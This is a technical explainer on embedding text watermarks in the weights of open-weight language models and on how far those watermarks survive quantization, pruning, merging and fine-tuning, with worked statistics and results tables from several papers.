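# Watermarking open-weight language models and whether the watermark survives modification

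## How can a watermark be built into a model's weights?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's output that readers can't notice but a detector with the right key can find. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add the pattern while the model writes. It can't ensure this for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and run the model elsewhere. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a watermark built into the weights stays detectable after users compress, merge or retrain the model. Every method tested lost most of its signal under at least one common modification. The paper uses "open-source" for any model with downloadable weights, but "open-weight" is more exact because many such models come without their training data or code.

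### The green-list watermark

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a sampling routine uses them to draw the next token. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) describes a scheme that adds a watermark after the model computes the logits and before the next token is drawn. The scheme is called KGW, after the initials of the paper's first three authors. It is a generation-time watermark, which means it changes how the model samples tokens but doesn't change the weights.

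1. It hashes the previous k tokens with a secret key (k = 1 in the original scheme) and seeds a random-number generator with the result.
2. With that generator it picks a fraction γ of the vocabulary as "green". The rest is "red".
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax and samples as usual.

Given the key and the text, the detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are green, without needing the model.

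In a 200-token text with γ = 0.25, a writer who doesn't know the key would choose green tokens about a quarter of the time. The expected count is therefore 50, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1. If the detector counts 80 green tokens, the text scores (80 − 50) / 6.1 ≈ 4.9 standard deviations above chance. Under the normal approximation, about one in two million unmarked texts would score that high.

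A δ of 2 is easily enough to produce such a count. It multiplies each green token's softmax weight by e² ≈ 7.4, so if the green tokens held 0.25 of the probability before, they now hold (0.25 × 7.4) / (0.25 × 7.4 + 0.75) ≈ 0.71. At that rate, 200 tokens would contain about 142 green ones. Real text contains fewer, because at many steps only one token is likely. After "Barack", for example, the model puts almost all the probability on "Obama", and multiplying the weights of other tokens by 7.4 hardly changes that. In tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, 200-token texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance and at most 176 under the softmax formula. Even so, 98.4% of the texts passed a threshold of four standard deviations above chance, which unmarked text passes about three times in 100,000.

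Repetition can distort this calculation. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name thirty times contains thirty green tokens from one coincidence. The proposed remedy is to count each repeated pair only once.

Raising the detection threshold means fewer unmarked texts are flagged, but more marked texts are missed. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmarked texts that the detector flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of marked texts that it flags. In the example, a threshold of about 60 green tokens gives an FPR of 5%, and one of about 64 gives 1%. "TPR at 5% FPR" is the share of marked texts with more than about 60 green tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues use it as their main measure. They chose 5% to suit the present strength of watermarks in open-weight models, but they grant that it is high for practical use. A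 school that checked 1,000 honest essays at that setting would accuse about 50 students.

Favouring green tokens also lowers the text's quality somewhat, since the model sometimes passes over a better red token. Researchers usually gauge this with perplexity (PPL), a measure of how surprising a text is to a second, reference model. If the reference model gives each of the 200 tokens a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10; in general it is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. Lower is better, although text that repeats itself in a loop also scores low. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, measured a perplexity of 11.8 for unmarked text from the open-weight model Llama 2 7B. With KGW at k = 1, perplexity rose to 12.7 for δ = 1 and 16.5 for δ = 2.

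### Why the signal has to sit in the weights

KGW exists only in the sampling code, so the watermark is added after the network has computed its probabilities. Someone who has downloaded the weights can sample from those probabilities with any routine. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a user gets back the original, unmarked model with no loss of quality.

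Users may generate unmarked text without meaning to, because their software may not implement a watermark applied during sampling or may leave it off by default. For ordinary sampling to produce marked text, the network's output probabilities must already carry the watermark. A weight-embedded watermark therefore consists of a procedure that turns the original weights and a key into new weights, and a detector. The developer publishes only the new weights, since anyone with the originals could generate unmarked text.

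### Distillation: training the watermark in

Gu and colleagues start from a watermark that already works during sampling and train a model to imitate it. The "teacher" is a model with, say, KGW switched on. The "student" usually starts as a copy of the same model without it. For each position in a large set of ordinary texts, the teacher produces its next-token probabilities q, including the green boost, and the student produces its own probabilities p. Training minimises the average of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

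KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(i) log( q(i) / p(i) ), summed over all tokens i in the vocabulary.

The divergence is zero only when p equals q. In the worked example, the teacher assigns a probability of 0.71 to green tokens and the untrained student assigns them 0.25, so the divergence at that position is about 0.47. The student can eliminate it only by learning which tokens are green in each context. The training texts don't need to be watermarked, because they serve only as contexts.

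The KL loss requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a vocabulary shared by the teacher and student. A sampling variant needs neither. The teacher generates a large body of watermarked text, and the student trains on it in the ordinary way, by raising the probability of each token in that text. Both variants use the original watermark's detector.

Besides KGW, the researchers distilled KTH, a watermark from *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). Its key is a long sequence of random vectors, each with a number between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. At step j, the sampling code takes the j-th vector ξ and picks the token i with the largest ξ(i)^(1/p(i)), which favours tokens with both a high probability and a high random number. Averaged over random keys, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it, so the scheme is called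 distortion-free. The detector measures how well a text aligns with the key sequence, allowing for inserted and deleted words. Randomly shifting the key's starting point lets the same prompt produce different texts.

How well a student model learns a watermark depends heavily on which watermark is used. The table gives results from Gu and colleagues for Llama 2 7B on 200-token continuations of news text. Each cell gives the detector's median p-value (smaller means a stronger signal, and unmarked text gives 0.5) and then the perplexity. The test for KTH cannot produce p-values below 0.0001.

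| Watermark | Teacher, marked during sampling | Student, KL loss | Student, sampling variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, k = 0, δ = 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶; 17.5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷; 17.3 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵; 20.3 |
| KGW, k = 1, δ = 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸; 16.5 | 7 × 10⁻⁹; 17.6 | 8 × 10⁻⁷; 19.2 |
| KGW, k = 2, δ = 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸; 16.8 | 0.1; 17.7 | 0.1; 19.8 |
| KTH, no shift | 0.0001; 10.5 | 0.0001; 16.5 | 0.0001; 15.1 |
| KTH, 256 shifts | 0.0001; 10.8 | 0.08; 11.3 | 0.0001; 11.3 |

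With k = 0, there is a single green list for all contexts, and the student matches the teacher. With k = 1, the student must learn a different list for each preceding token, which it does less sharply but well enough for reliable detection. With k = 2, the list depends on a pair of tokens, and the signal nearly vanishes. Training five times as long lowered the median p-value for k = 2 from 0.1 to 0.012, so the student can learn the pattern, but slowly. KTH is much less appealing once a student has to learn it. Without the shift, the student's perplexity is about 50% higher than the teacher's, presumably because training on one fixed key gives the student a permanent bias toward the tokens that key favors. With 256 shifts, the text stays close to normal, but the KL student's watermark is too weak to rely on.

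Ordinary changes to the sampling settings do not weaken the watermark. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely tokens, strengthened the signal. The median p-value for the KL student of KGW with k = 1 fell from 7 × 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² when the student always chose the most likely token. A generation-time watermark lacks this robustness on an open-weight model.

Distilling a watermark into a model's weights requires a training run. The KL variant took about six hours on four A100 graphics processors. The sampling variant took about four hours, after the teacher had generated 640,000 samples of 256 tokens each. Both require much less compute than training a language model from scratch, and distillation has remained a common starting point. For example, *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) builds on it. Gloaguen and colleagues used the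 KL loss for both of their distilled watermarks, called KGW-D (k = 1, γ = 0.25, δ = 2) and KTH-D (a key of 256 vectors, no shift).

Xu, Yao and Liu (2024) describe another training method in *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*. They train the model together with a detector, which is also a language model, and reward the model for text the detector recognises. The ETH group left this method out because they could not get text of sufficient quality from it.

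### Unremovable: noise on the output scores

Christ and colleagues edit the model directly, without training. For each token i in the vocabulary, they draw a random number Δ(i) from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε, and add it to the token's logit as a permanent bias in the last layer. These numbers are the key. The effect resembles KGW with k = 0, except that the bias varies continuously across tokens instead of taking one value for green tokens and another for red. At ε = 0.6, the setting in the ETH experiments, a bias one standard deviation above the mean multiplies a token's unnormalized probability by about 1.8, and a bias one standard deviation below multiplies it by about 0.55.

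To detect the watermark, Christ and colleagues add up the Δ values of the set S of distinct tokens in the text. They count the text as watermarked if S is large enough and the sum exceeds |S| × ε² × τ, where |S| is the number of distinct tokens and τ is a constant that sets the threshold. Text written without the key is unrelated to the Δ values, so its sum is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation ε√|S|. Dividing the sum by ε√|S| gives a standard score. Boosted tokens appear more often in watermarked text, and in the ideal case, where the model has many plausible next tokens, each distinct token adds about ε² to the sum on average. The expected score is then ε√|S|, or 6 for 100 distinct tokens at ε = 0.6. Real text scores lower because the next token is often nearly certain with or without the boost, as with "Obama" after "Barack".

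The sum includes each distinct token only once. Otherwise, a word that occurs twenty times would add the same random number twenty times, and the spread of the sum would no longer be ε√|S|.

Gloaguen and colleagues print a different statistic, which sums over all tokens and divides by σ times the length of the text (σ is their symbol for ε). For 200 distinct tokens, its standard deviation in unmarked text is about 0.07 rather than 1. Its expected value in marked text is only about 0.6, below the 1.64 threshold of a standard test at 5% FPR, so the test as printed would flag almost nothing. But the paper reports detecting nearly all marked texts from the unmodified model, so the error is probably in the printed formula, not the experiment.

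The claim that the watermark is "unremovable" rests on a theorem with a strong assumption, namely that the user's best guess about the original biases is a normal distribution centred on the marked ones. Such a user does not know which way to change the biases to remove the mark. With a vocabulary of n tokens, adding the mark moves the biases by a distance of order √n, while removing it takes a distance of order n/√(log n), enough to ruin the text. The proof for detection from text also assumes that the user changes only these biases.

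Current models fit that premise badly. Gloaguen and colleagues note that no prominent open-weight architecture has a bias in its last layer, so the developer has to add one, and a user can switch it off. In the theorem's terms, the user has no uncertainty about the original biases, because they were all zero.

The guarantee is also loose at realistic lengths. At ε = 0.3 it is informative only for responses with at least about 125 distinct tokens, and most of the roughly 300-token responses in the experiments of Christ and colleagues had fewer than 100. In practice the detector does better than the bound suggests, and it detected at least 80% of responses from the small model OPT-1.3B at ε = 0.5 and above. The method needs no training and detection is a simple sum, so its main drawback is that it changes the model's architecture.

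### GaussMark: noise in the existing weights

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds a small, normally distributed random number to each entry of one weight matrix in the feed-forward part of a single layer. This noise, ξ, is the watermark key. The architecture doesn't change, so there is no extra layer to reveal the watermark, and the marked model runs at full speed in any standard software.

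Nobody can read such a mark off the text by counting tokens, because a change deep inside the network shifts the probabilities in a different way in every context. The detector uses calculus instead. For a text y it computes the gradient g of log p(y), the log-probability that the original model assigns to the text, with respect to the entries of the chosen matrix. The gradient is the direction in which one would have to nudge those weights to make this particular text more likely. If the text came from the model with ξ added, a nudge along ξ should make it more likely, so g and ξ should point in somewhat similar directions. The test statistic measures how far they do:

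ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ ‖g‖),

where ⟨ξ, g⟩ is the inner product of key and gradient, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For small σ, the inner product approximates the log of the ratio between the text's probability under the marked model and its probability under the original, which is close to what an ideal test would use.

If a text was written without knowledge of the key, ξ is random and independent of g. Projecting normal noise onto a fixed direction gives a normal variable, so ψ follows a standard normal distribution exactly, regardless of who or what wrote the text or how repetitive it is. A threshold of 1.64 therefore gives a 5% false positive rate without calibration on sample texts, which is a stronger guarantee than the plain green-token count offers.

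The previous idea is also a special case of GaussMark. If the noise is added to an output bias, the gradient entry for each token is the token's count minus its expected count under the model. The statistic is then a weighted sum of Δ values, much like the one in Unremovable but corrected for how often the model would have produced each token anyway.

GaussMark seems to reduce quality only slightly. On GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.1% with the watermark and 63.0% without it. Mistral 7B and Phi 3.5 Mini scored slightly higher with it, and all three differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The watermark was hardest to detect on Phi 3.5 Mini, whose output is more predictable. In the GaussMark paper's comparison with KGW, GaussMark was somewhat harder to detect and less robust to text edits, but it reduced quality less.

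Most of the computation happens at detection. The detector has to run the text forward through the whole network and then backward as far as the chosen matrix. Block and colleagues report that this takes less than a second for 1,000 tokens on a graphics processor with the model already loaded, whereas KGW needs only a hash function and a counter. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025), which describes a later method that fine-tunes the model to strengthen the same signal, makes explicit that the detector must also keep a copy of the unmarked model. That copy must be guarded as closely as the key, because anyone who has it can subtract it from the published weights to get the key.

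In principle, the formula also requires the prompt that produced the text, which a detector seldom has. The p-values barely changed when the researchers corrupted the prompt, which suggests this matters little. Each new model also requires a new search for a layer and noise level that leave a strong mark without harming the model. For Llama 2 7B, the ETH group chose a matrix in the 31st layer with σ = 0.018.

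## Which modifications remove the watermark?

People seldom run an open-weight model exactly as its developer released it. They compress it to fit a smaller graphics card, combine it with another model or train it on their own data, and many share the result. Gloaguen and colleagues cite almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with over 200 million downloads, as evidence that this is common. They therefore add durability to the usual requirements for a watermark. Durability is how well a watermark stays detectable in a model's text after someone modifies the model's weights. It differs from robustness, which concerns changes to the text itself, such as paraphrasing.

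Durability in this sense concerns users who change the model for ordinary reasons, without trying to remove the watermark and perhaps without knowing it is there.

### The four modifications

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. The 7 billion weights of Llama 2 7B take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The weights have to be rounded, because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. Some methods (INT8, NF4) fix the rounding rule in advance, and others (HQQ, GPTQ) choose it to minimise the error for each model. The ETH group tested both kinds at 8 and 4 bits, but not below 4 bits, where the text became too poor to be worth testing.

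Pruning sets some weights to zero. The three methods tested, WANDA, GBLM and SparseGPT, use the model's behaviour on sample text to pick the weights whose removal should disturb it least. The researchers removed 20% and then 50% of the weights. They left out methods that delete whole rows or layers, because those usually need further training to repair the model.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models without training, for example to give one model their combined skills. According to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Hugging Face hosts over 40,000 merged models. The 2025 tests merged each watermarked model with the original, unmarked Llama 2 7B.

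Fine-tuning is further training on new data. The group used two datasets: OpenWebText, a broad collection of web pages, and OpenMathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. They trained for 500 or 2,500 steps. On OpenWebText, each step covered 32 passages of 512 tokens, for a total of about 8 million or 41 million tokens, respectively.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, an alternative that uses fewer resources, freezes the model and adds the product of two thin matrices to each selected weight matrix, training only the thin matrices. The group used thin matrices with a width of 16 and attached them only to the four attention matrices in each layer, which gave about 17 million trainable numbers, or 0.25% of the model.

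### What survived

The group generated 100 completions of 200 tokens from each modified model, using the first 50 tokens of news articles from the web-text collection C4 as prompts. They measured median perplexity under Llama 3 8B to check that the modified models still wrote acceptable text. The table shows the TPR at 5% FPR, in per cent, for some of the settings. Unwatermarked text would score about 5.

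| Modification | KGW-D | KTH-D | GaussMark | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 81 | 99 | 98 |
| Quantization to 4 bits (GPTQ) | 99 | 78 | 96 | 99 |
| Pruning of 50% (GBLM) | 98 | 76 | 91 | not tested |
| Half-and-half merge with the unmarked model | 50 | 15 | 68 | 93 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35 | 9 | 48 | 24 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 76 | 14 | 86 | 94 |
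| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 500 steps | 75 | 18 | 69 | 67 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on mathematics, 500 steps | 99 | 58 | 97 | 98 |

Quantization and pruning weakened the watermark only slightly, even at the harshest settings. The pruning row shows GBLM because it weakened GaussMark the most of the three methods. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't prune Unremovable because the pruning software assumes a standard architecture. They reason that a good compression method changes the model's behaviour as little as possible, and the watermark is part of that behaviour. Rounding errors also have no systematic relation to the key, so they weaken the signal slightly without cancelling it.

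### Merging dilutes the mark

The group merged models with spherical linear interpolation (SLERP). It treats the marked weights θ_wm and the original weights θ₀ as two vectors with an angle Ω between them, and moves a fraction t of the way from the first to the second:

SLERP(θ_wm, θ₀, t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_wm + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ₀.

A watermark that makes only small changes to existing weights leaves Ω small. For small angles sin x ≈ x, and the formula becomes an ordinary weighted average:

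(1 − t) θ_wm + t θ₀ = θ₀ + (1 − t)(θ_wm − θ₀).

The difference θ_wm − θ₀ carries the watermark, and a merge at t = 0.5 keeps about half of it, even when the angle Ω is not small. The exact factor is 1 / (2 cos(Ω/2)), which is only 0.54 at 45 degrees.

Unremovable instead adds its watermark as a bias that the original model lacks, so the merge combines the bias with a vector of zeros. The angle to a zero vector is undefined, and the group sets it to 90 degrees. The zero vector adds nothing to the merge, so the result is the bias multiplied by sin((1 − t) × 90°). At t = 0.5, the bias keeps sin 45° ≈ 71% of its size. The next table compares the surviving share of the watermark with the TPR at 5% FPR.

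| t | Small weight change kept | KGW-D | GaussMark | Bias kept | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 98% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 82% | 82% | 89% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 68% | 71% | 93% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 17% | 33% | 45% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 4% | 10% | 16% | 35% |

The scaling explains only part of the difference. Unremovable has a much higher detection rate at t = 0.7, where it keeps 45% of its bias, than KGW-D has at t = 0.5, where it keeps 50% of its weight change. One likely reason is that the bias adds directly to the logits, so shrinking it weakens the signal roughly in proportion. In the ideal case described earlier, the expected score for 100 distinct tokens would fall from 6 to 2.7 standard deviations, still above the threshold of 1.64.

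KGW-D's signal depends on weights throughout the network, and halving the change to those weights removes more than half of the signal. A TPR of 50% means the median text scores at the threshold, about 1.64 standard deviations. The same distillation recipe gave unmodified students a median p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁹, or about 5.7 standard deviations, so the merge seems to have removed around 70% of the signal. KTH-D did worst, falling from 81% to 52% at t = 0.1.

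Some of Unremovable's advantage comes from the 90-degree convention. Under a plain weighted average, its bias would also shrink by half at t = 0.5.

Tests on newer models give similar results. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, a half-and-half SLERP merge with unmarked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct cut detection of GaussMark from 89% to 34% and of KTH-D from 90% to about 2%, at the stricter false positive rate of 1%. How much of the watermark survives also depends on the merging formula. TIES, which keeps the largest differences between models instead of averaging everything, left KGW-D detectable in 80% of English texts.

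### Fine-tuning trains the mark away

Even 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text weakened every method's watermark more than a half-and-half merge did. After 2,500 steps, detection rates were between 10% and 29%. Gloaguen and colleagues find this unsurprising, since fine-tuning trains a model to match the distribution of its training text, which has no watermark.

Fine-tuning KGW-D on OpenWebText directly reduces its preference for green tokens. In training, the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token actually came next. Suppose the marked model gives green tokens a total probability of 0.71, as in the earlier example, while green tokens make up 25% of the training text. Averaged over many positions, the gradients on the green logits add up to 0.71 − 0.25 = 0.46. Training therefore lowers those logits, reversing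 the effect of distillation, until the model's share of green tokens matches that of the text. OpenWebText was also the dataset used to distill KGW-D and KTH-D, so the fine-tuning covers the kind of context in which the students learned the mark.

A controlled test in *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 8B model with a distilled KGW watermark on three kinds of text. Ordinary text made the watermark undetectable, while watermarked text preserved it. Text generated with the watermark inverted, so that red tokens dominated, also weakened it sharply. The damage thus comes from what the training text contains, and further training by itself does little harm.

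Gloaguen and colleagues attribute Unremovable's good score after 500 LoRA steps to LoRA's inability to change the added bias. But full fine-tuning probably barely changes it either. At the learning rate used (10⁻⁵), 500 steps move a typical weight by at most about 0.005, while the biases have a standard deviation of 0.6. It seems more likely that training adjusts other weights to offset the bias. Each logit sums contributions from 4,096 weights in the last layer, and small shifts in all of them can cancel a bias of that size. Offsetting by other weights would also explain why Unremovable fell to 62% after 2,500 LoRA steps on web text, even though LoRA left the bias unchanged.

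LoRA weakened every method's watermark less than full fine-tuning did, presumably because it trains so few parameters. It also did not change the matrix that holds GaussMark's noise.

Full fine-tuning on web text for 500 steps removed both the watermark and the loss in quality it had caused. The median perplexity of KGW-D's output fell from 6.6 to 5.7, and KTH-D's fell from 9.7 to 5.3, so users would have no reason to suspect that they had lost anything.

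### The mark fades fastest in the tuned domain

Fine-tuning on mathematics does less damage to the watermarks in the first table, which scores them on news text. Mathematical training rarely covers the contexts in which a model writes news, so it leaves much of the watermark there intact. But someone who trains a model on mathematics will mostly use it for mathematics, so the ETH group had the mathematics-tuned models write 200-token answers to GSM-8K problems. None of the watermarks was durable on those answers.

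*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* gives a more detailed breakdown for KGW-D on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The rows show the fine-tuning data, the columns show the kind of text tested, and the values are true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| Fine-tuned on | English | German | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| German | 35% | 14% | 25% |
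| Mathematics | 35% | 41% | 21% |
| French | 52% | 42% | 21% |

The clearest evidence of a domain effect comes from German text, where detection was 14% after German fine-tuning and just over 40% after the other two. The evidence from mathematics is weaker, because detection on mathematical text fell to 21% after French fine-tuning too. Mathematical text seems to lose its watermark easily whatever the training data, perhaps because a calculation often leaves only one plausible next token. Detection on English text also fell sharply in every row, so testing on general text doesn't guarantee a high detection rate.

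Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, is one of the most common uses of fine-tuning. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) tested the older watermarks by training marked versions of Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca instruction dataset, using LoRA for one pass through the data. At 1% FPR, KGW-D was still detectable in 95% of news texts but in only 9% of answers to instructions. The figures were 78% and 30% for GaussMark, and 97% and 71% for Unremovable. They ran Unremovable at a stronger setting than the ETH group did, with a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 0.6.

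Bakshi and colleagues report no detection rates on instruction answers before fine-tuning, so the gap may partly reflect answers that were already harder to watermark. The 9% is an average over three random seeds with a spread of 13.5 points, so results varied widely between runs. Even so, a developer who checked only news text would have concluded that KGW-D had survived.

### Limits of the 2025 tests

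Each detection rate in the 2025 tests is based on 100 texts. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points, so the 95% interval is about ±10 points. KGW-D's fall from 99% to 35% is far outside that range, but chance could explain GaussMark's lead over KGW-D in the same row (48% to 35%) and KTH-D's rise from 81% to 89% after SparseGPT removed half the weights. Some perplexities are also odd, such as KGW-D's, which was better after WANDA removed 50% of the weights (8.4) than after it removed 20% (10.0).

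The 5% false-positive rate (FPR) also makes weakened watermarks look more useful than they are. In Xue and colleagues' tests of KGW-D on Llama 3 8B, the detector found 30% of marked texts at 5% FPR and 12% at 1% after a half-and-half merge. After 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, it found 48% at 5% FPR and 20% at 1%.

At the stricter threshold, even quantization sometimes weakens detection. Zhao and colleagues found that INT8 cut detection of MarkTune, the fine-tuned relative of GaussMark, from 96% to 75% at 1% FPR. Xue and colleagues found that it cut detection of KGW-D from 83% to 73%. On Llama 2 7B, however, Bakshi and colleagues found that detection of KGW-D, GaussMark and Unremovable changed by no more than about one percentage point at both 8 and 4 bits. Compression still looks far less harmful than merging or fine-tuning, but a developer would need to test its effect on each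 watermark and model.

All the main results come from one model, Llama 2 7B, released in 2023. Gloaguen and colleagues give no reason for choosing it, though earlier work on distilled watermarks had used it too. Some of the milder results may not carry over to newer models. Full fine-tuning on mathematics left KGW-D at 75% after 500 steps on Llama 2 7B, while Xue and colleagues measured 48% after 300 steps on Llama 3 8B, although the two training runs may differ in other ways.

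The group left out fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from scores instead of from example texts, because its complexity made it much less common among users of open-weight models, at least as of early 2025. It might damage the watermark less, because the model would learn from its own watermarked output, but the 2025 tests can't show whether it does.

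They merged only with the unmarked base model because such a merge is easy to reproduce and should be harsher on the watermark than normal practice. People usually merge models from the same family, and if the developer released only a watermarked version, every model in that family would descend from it. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* later tested whether merging with the unmarked base is harsher by comparing these merges with more realistic ones that contained the same share of the marked model. The merge with the unmarked base had the lower detection rate in 93% of the configurations tested. The exceptions all involved mathematical text and a large share of a mathematics-tuned model. The result held for SLERP and plain averaging but not for TIES, where merging with the unmarked base harmed the watermark less than the realistic merges did.

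## Can a watermark be made to survive fine-tuning and merging?

Researchers have tried to make watermarks survive fine-tuning and merging by putting the watermark in different weights, training it for longer, simulating these changes during training and starting from a stronger signal. So far they have had more success against merging than against fine-tuning.

### Different weights and longer training

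Gloaguen and colleagues made two attempts themselves. The first uses a technique called contrastive task vectors to look for weights where the watermark might be safer. They distilled KGW into Llama 2 7B, which changed its weights from θ₀ to θ₁. They then fine-tuned the marked model on OpenWebText for 2,500 steps to remove the watermark, which gave θ₂. Finally, they went back to the original model and distilled the watermark again, this time training only the weights for which

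|θ₁ − θ₀| > |θ₂ − θ₀|.

A weight that fails this test is at least as far from its original value after fine-tuning as it was before. The researchers infer that fine-tuning cancelled the watermark through such weights, so they avoid them. This inference is debatable, because a weight can pass the test even when fine-tuning has undone most of the watermark's change to it. For example, a weight passes if distillation moved it from 0 to 0.010 and fine-tuning moved it back to 0.002.

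The gains were small and uneven. After a half-and-half merge with the unmarked model, the detector found 59% of texts, compared with 50% for ordinary KGW-D, a difference within sampling error for 100 texts. At t = 0.7 the figures were 34% and 17%, a gap less likely to be due to chance. Detection was also higher after 500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics (87% against 75%), but not after 500 steps on web text (34% against 35%). The method also raised the unmodified model's perplexity from 6.6 to 9.1. When Xue and colleagues tried it on Llama 3 8B, detection was only 4 points higher than with KGW-D after a half-and-half merge, and slightly lower after 300 steps of training on mathematics.

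The second attempt was to train the watermark in for longer. It compared three ways of distilling KGW into GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. The first was a short run of the usual kind on a pretrained model. The second started from the same pretrained model and trained for about 9 billion tokens. The third also used about 9 billion tokens but started from random weights, so the student learned to write and to watermark at the same time. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR, in per cent, on 1,000 general web texts.

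| Distillation | No fine-tuning | Web text, 500 steps | Web text, 2,500 steps | Mathematics, 500 steps | Mathematics, 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, from pretrained model | 99 | 74 | 47 | 80 | 48 |
| Long, from pretrained model | 100 | 90 | 63 | 95 | 81 |
| Long, from scratch | 100 | 89 | 57 | 98 | 91 |

Both long runs helped, and training from scratch helped most against fine-tuning on mathematics. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest this is because the from-scratch model had learned only watermarked predictions before fine-tuning. But the 91% figure is for general text, so it doesn't show that the model's mathematical answers would stay watermarked.

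Longer training also didn't make the watermark more durable. In a separate run, the group tested the distilled model every 20,000 steps, or roughly every 1.4 billion tokens. The first checkpoint was the most durable. Later ones scored up to 10 points lower at 1% FPR, and little changed after 80,000 steps. Distilling from scratch is also expensive, because the developer has to train an unmarked teacher and then pretrain the marked model from its predictions.

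### Simulating the damage during training

OpenMark, a method from Xue and colleagues, builds resistance to erasure into the training. They published it in October 2025 under the name PRO and revised it in November 2026.

OpenMark first makes the watermark easier to learn. KGW's hash function gives even similar contexts unrelated green lists, so OpenMark replaces it with a small neural network, M. A frozen text encoder turns the previous ten words into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. M uses the embedding to compute a value between −1 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, and the teacher adds these values, multiplied by a strength δ, to its logits. The student learns to match the teacher through the usual KL loss. OpenMark trains M on the same loss, so the watermarking rule shifts towards patterns the student can learn.

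M could minimise that loss by outputting zero everywhere, which would leave no watermark. Extra penalties therefore push its values away from zero, balance them across the vocabulary and stop it from favouring the same tokens in every context. The detector averages M's values for the tokens in a text. In a test, replacing M with a fixed neural network reduced detection at a 1% false positive rate from 92% to 86%.

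A second change to the training is meant to slow erasure. It uses an inverted teacher, which favours exactly the tokens that the watermark disfavours. If L_sim is the ordinary distillation loss and L_anti measures the student's distance from the inverted teacher, the student minimises

L_sim(θ) + β [ L_anti(θ) − L_anti(θ − s·g) ],

where g is the gradient of L_anti scaled to length 1 and s is a small step size. The bracket measures how much closer the student would get to the inverted teacher by taking one step in the steepest direction. Penalising this quantity steers the student towards weights from which such a step achieves little. Ordinary fine-tuning data pushes a marked model in a similar direction, so it should then erase the watermark more slowly.

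The next table compares OpenMark on Llama 3 8B with the best score among three earlier distilled watermarks: KGW-D, KTH-D and the version with contrastive task vectors. Each cell gives the TPR at 5% FPR, followed by the TPR at 1% FPR.

| Modification | OpenMark | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99%; 92% | 96%; 84% |
| Half-and-half merge with the unmarked model | 57%; 28% | 34%; 14% |
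| Mathematics, 300 steps | 70%; 43% | 48%; 22% |
| Mathematics, 1,500 steps | 37%; 17% | 23%; 8% |
| Code, 1,500 steps | 39%; 17% | 30%; 12% |

OpenMark's lead is consistent, but part of it comes from a stronger signal at the start. To isolate the effect of the erasure penalty, Xue and colleagues switched it off and measured the AUC, the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one. Before merging, the AUC was 0.99 in both cases. After a half merge, it was 0.87 with the penalty and 0.82 without it. The penalty therefore gives a modest gain, but it needs careful tuning because much larger values of s or β made the result worse.

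The comparison leaves out GaussMark and Unremovable. It also covers fine-tuning only on mathematics and code, whereas fine-tuning on broad web text damaged watermarks the most in the 2025 tests.

Merge-Adversarial Training, the method in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, simulates the modification more directly. At every training step it mixes the student's weights θ with the original weights θ₀:

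θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀,

with α drawn at random between 0.1 and 1. It then applies the distillation loss to the mixture instead of the student:

L(θ) = average over texts of Σ KL( w(p_θ₀) ‖ p_θM ), summed over the positions in each text.

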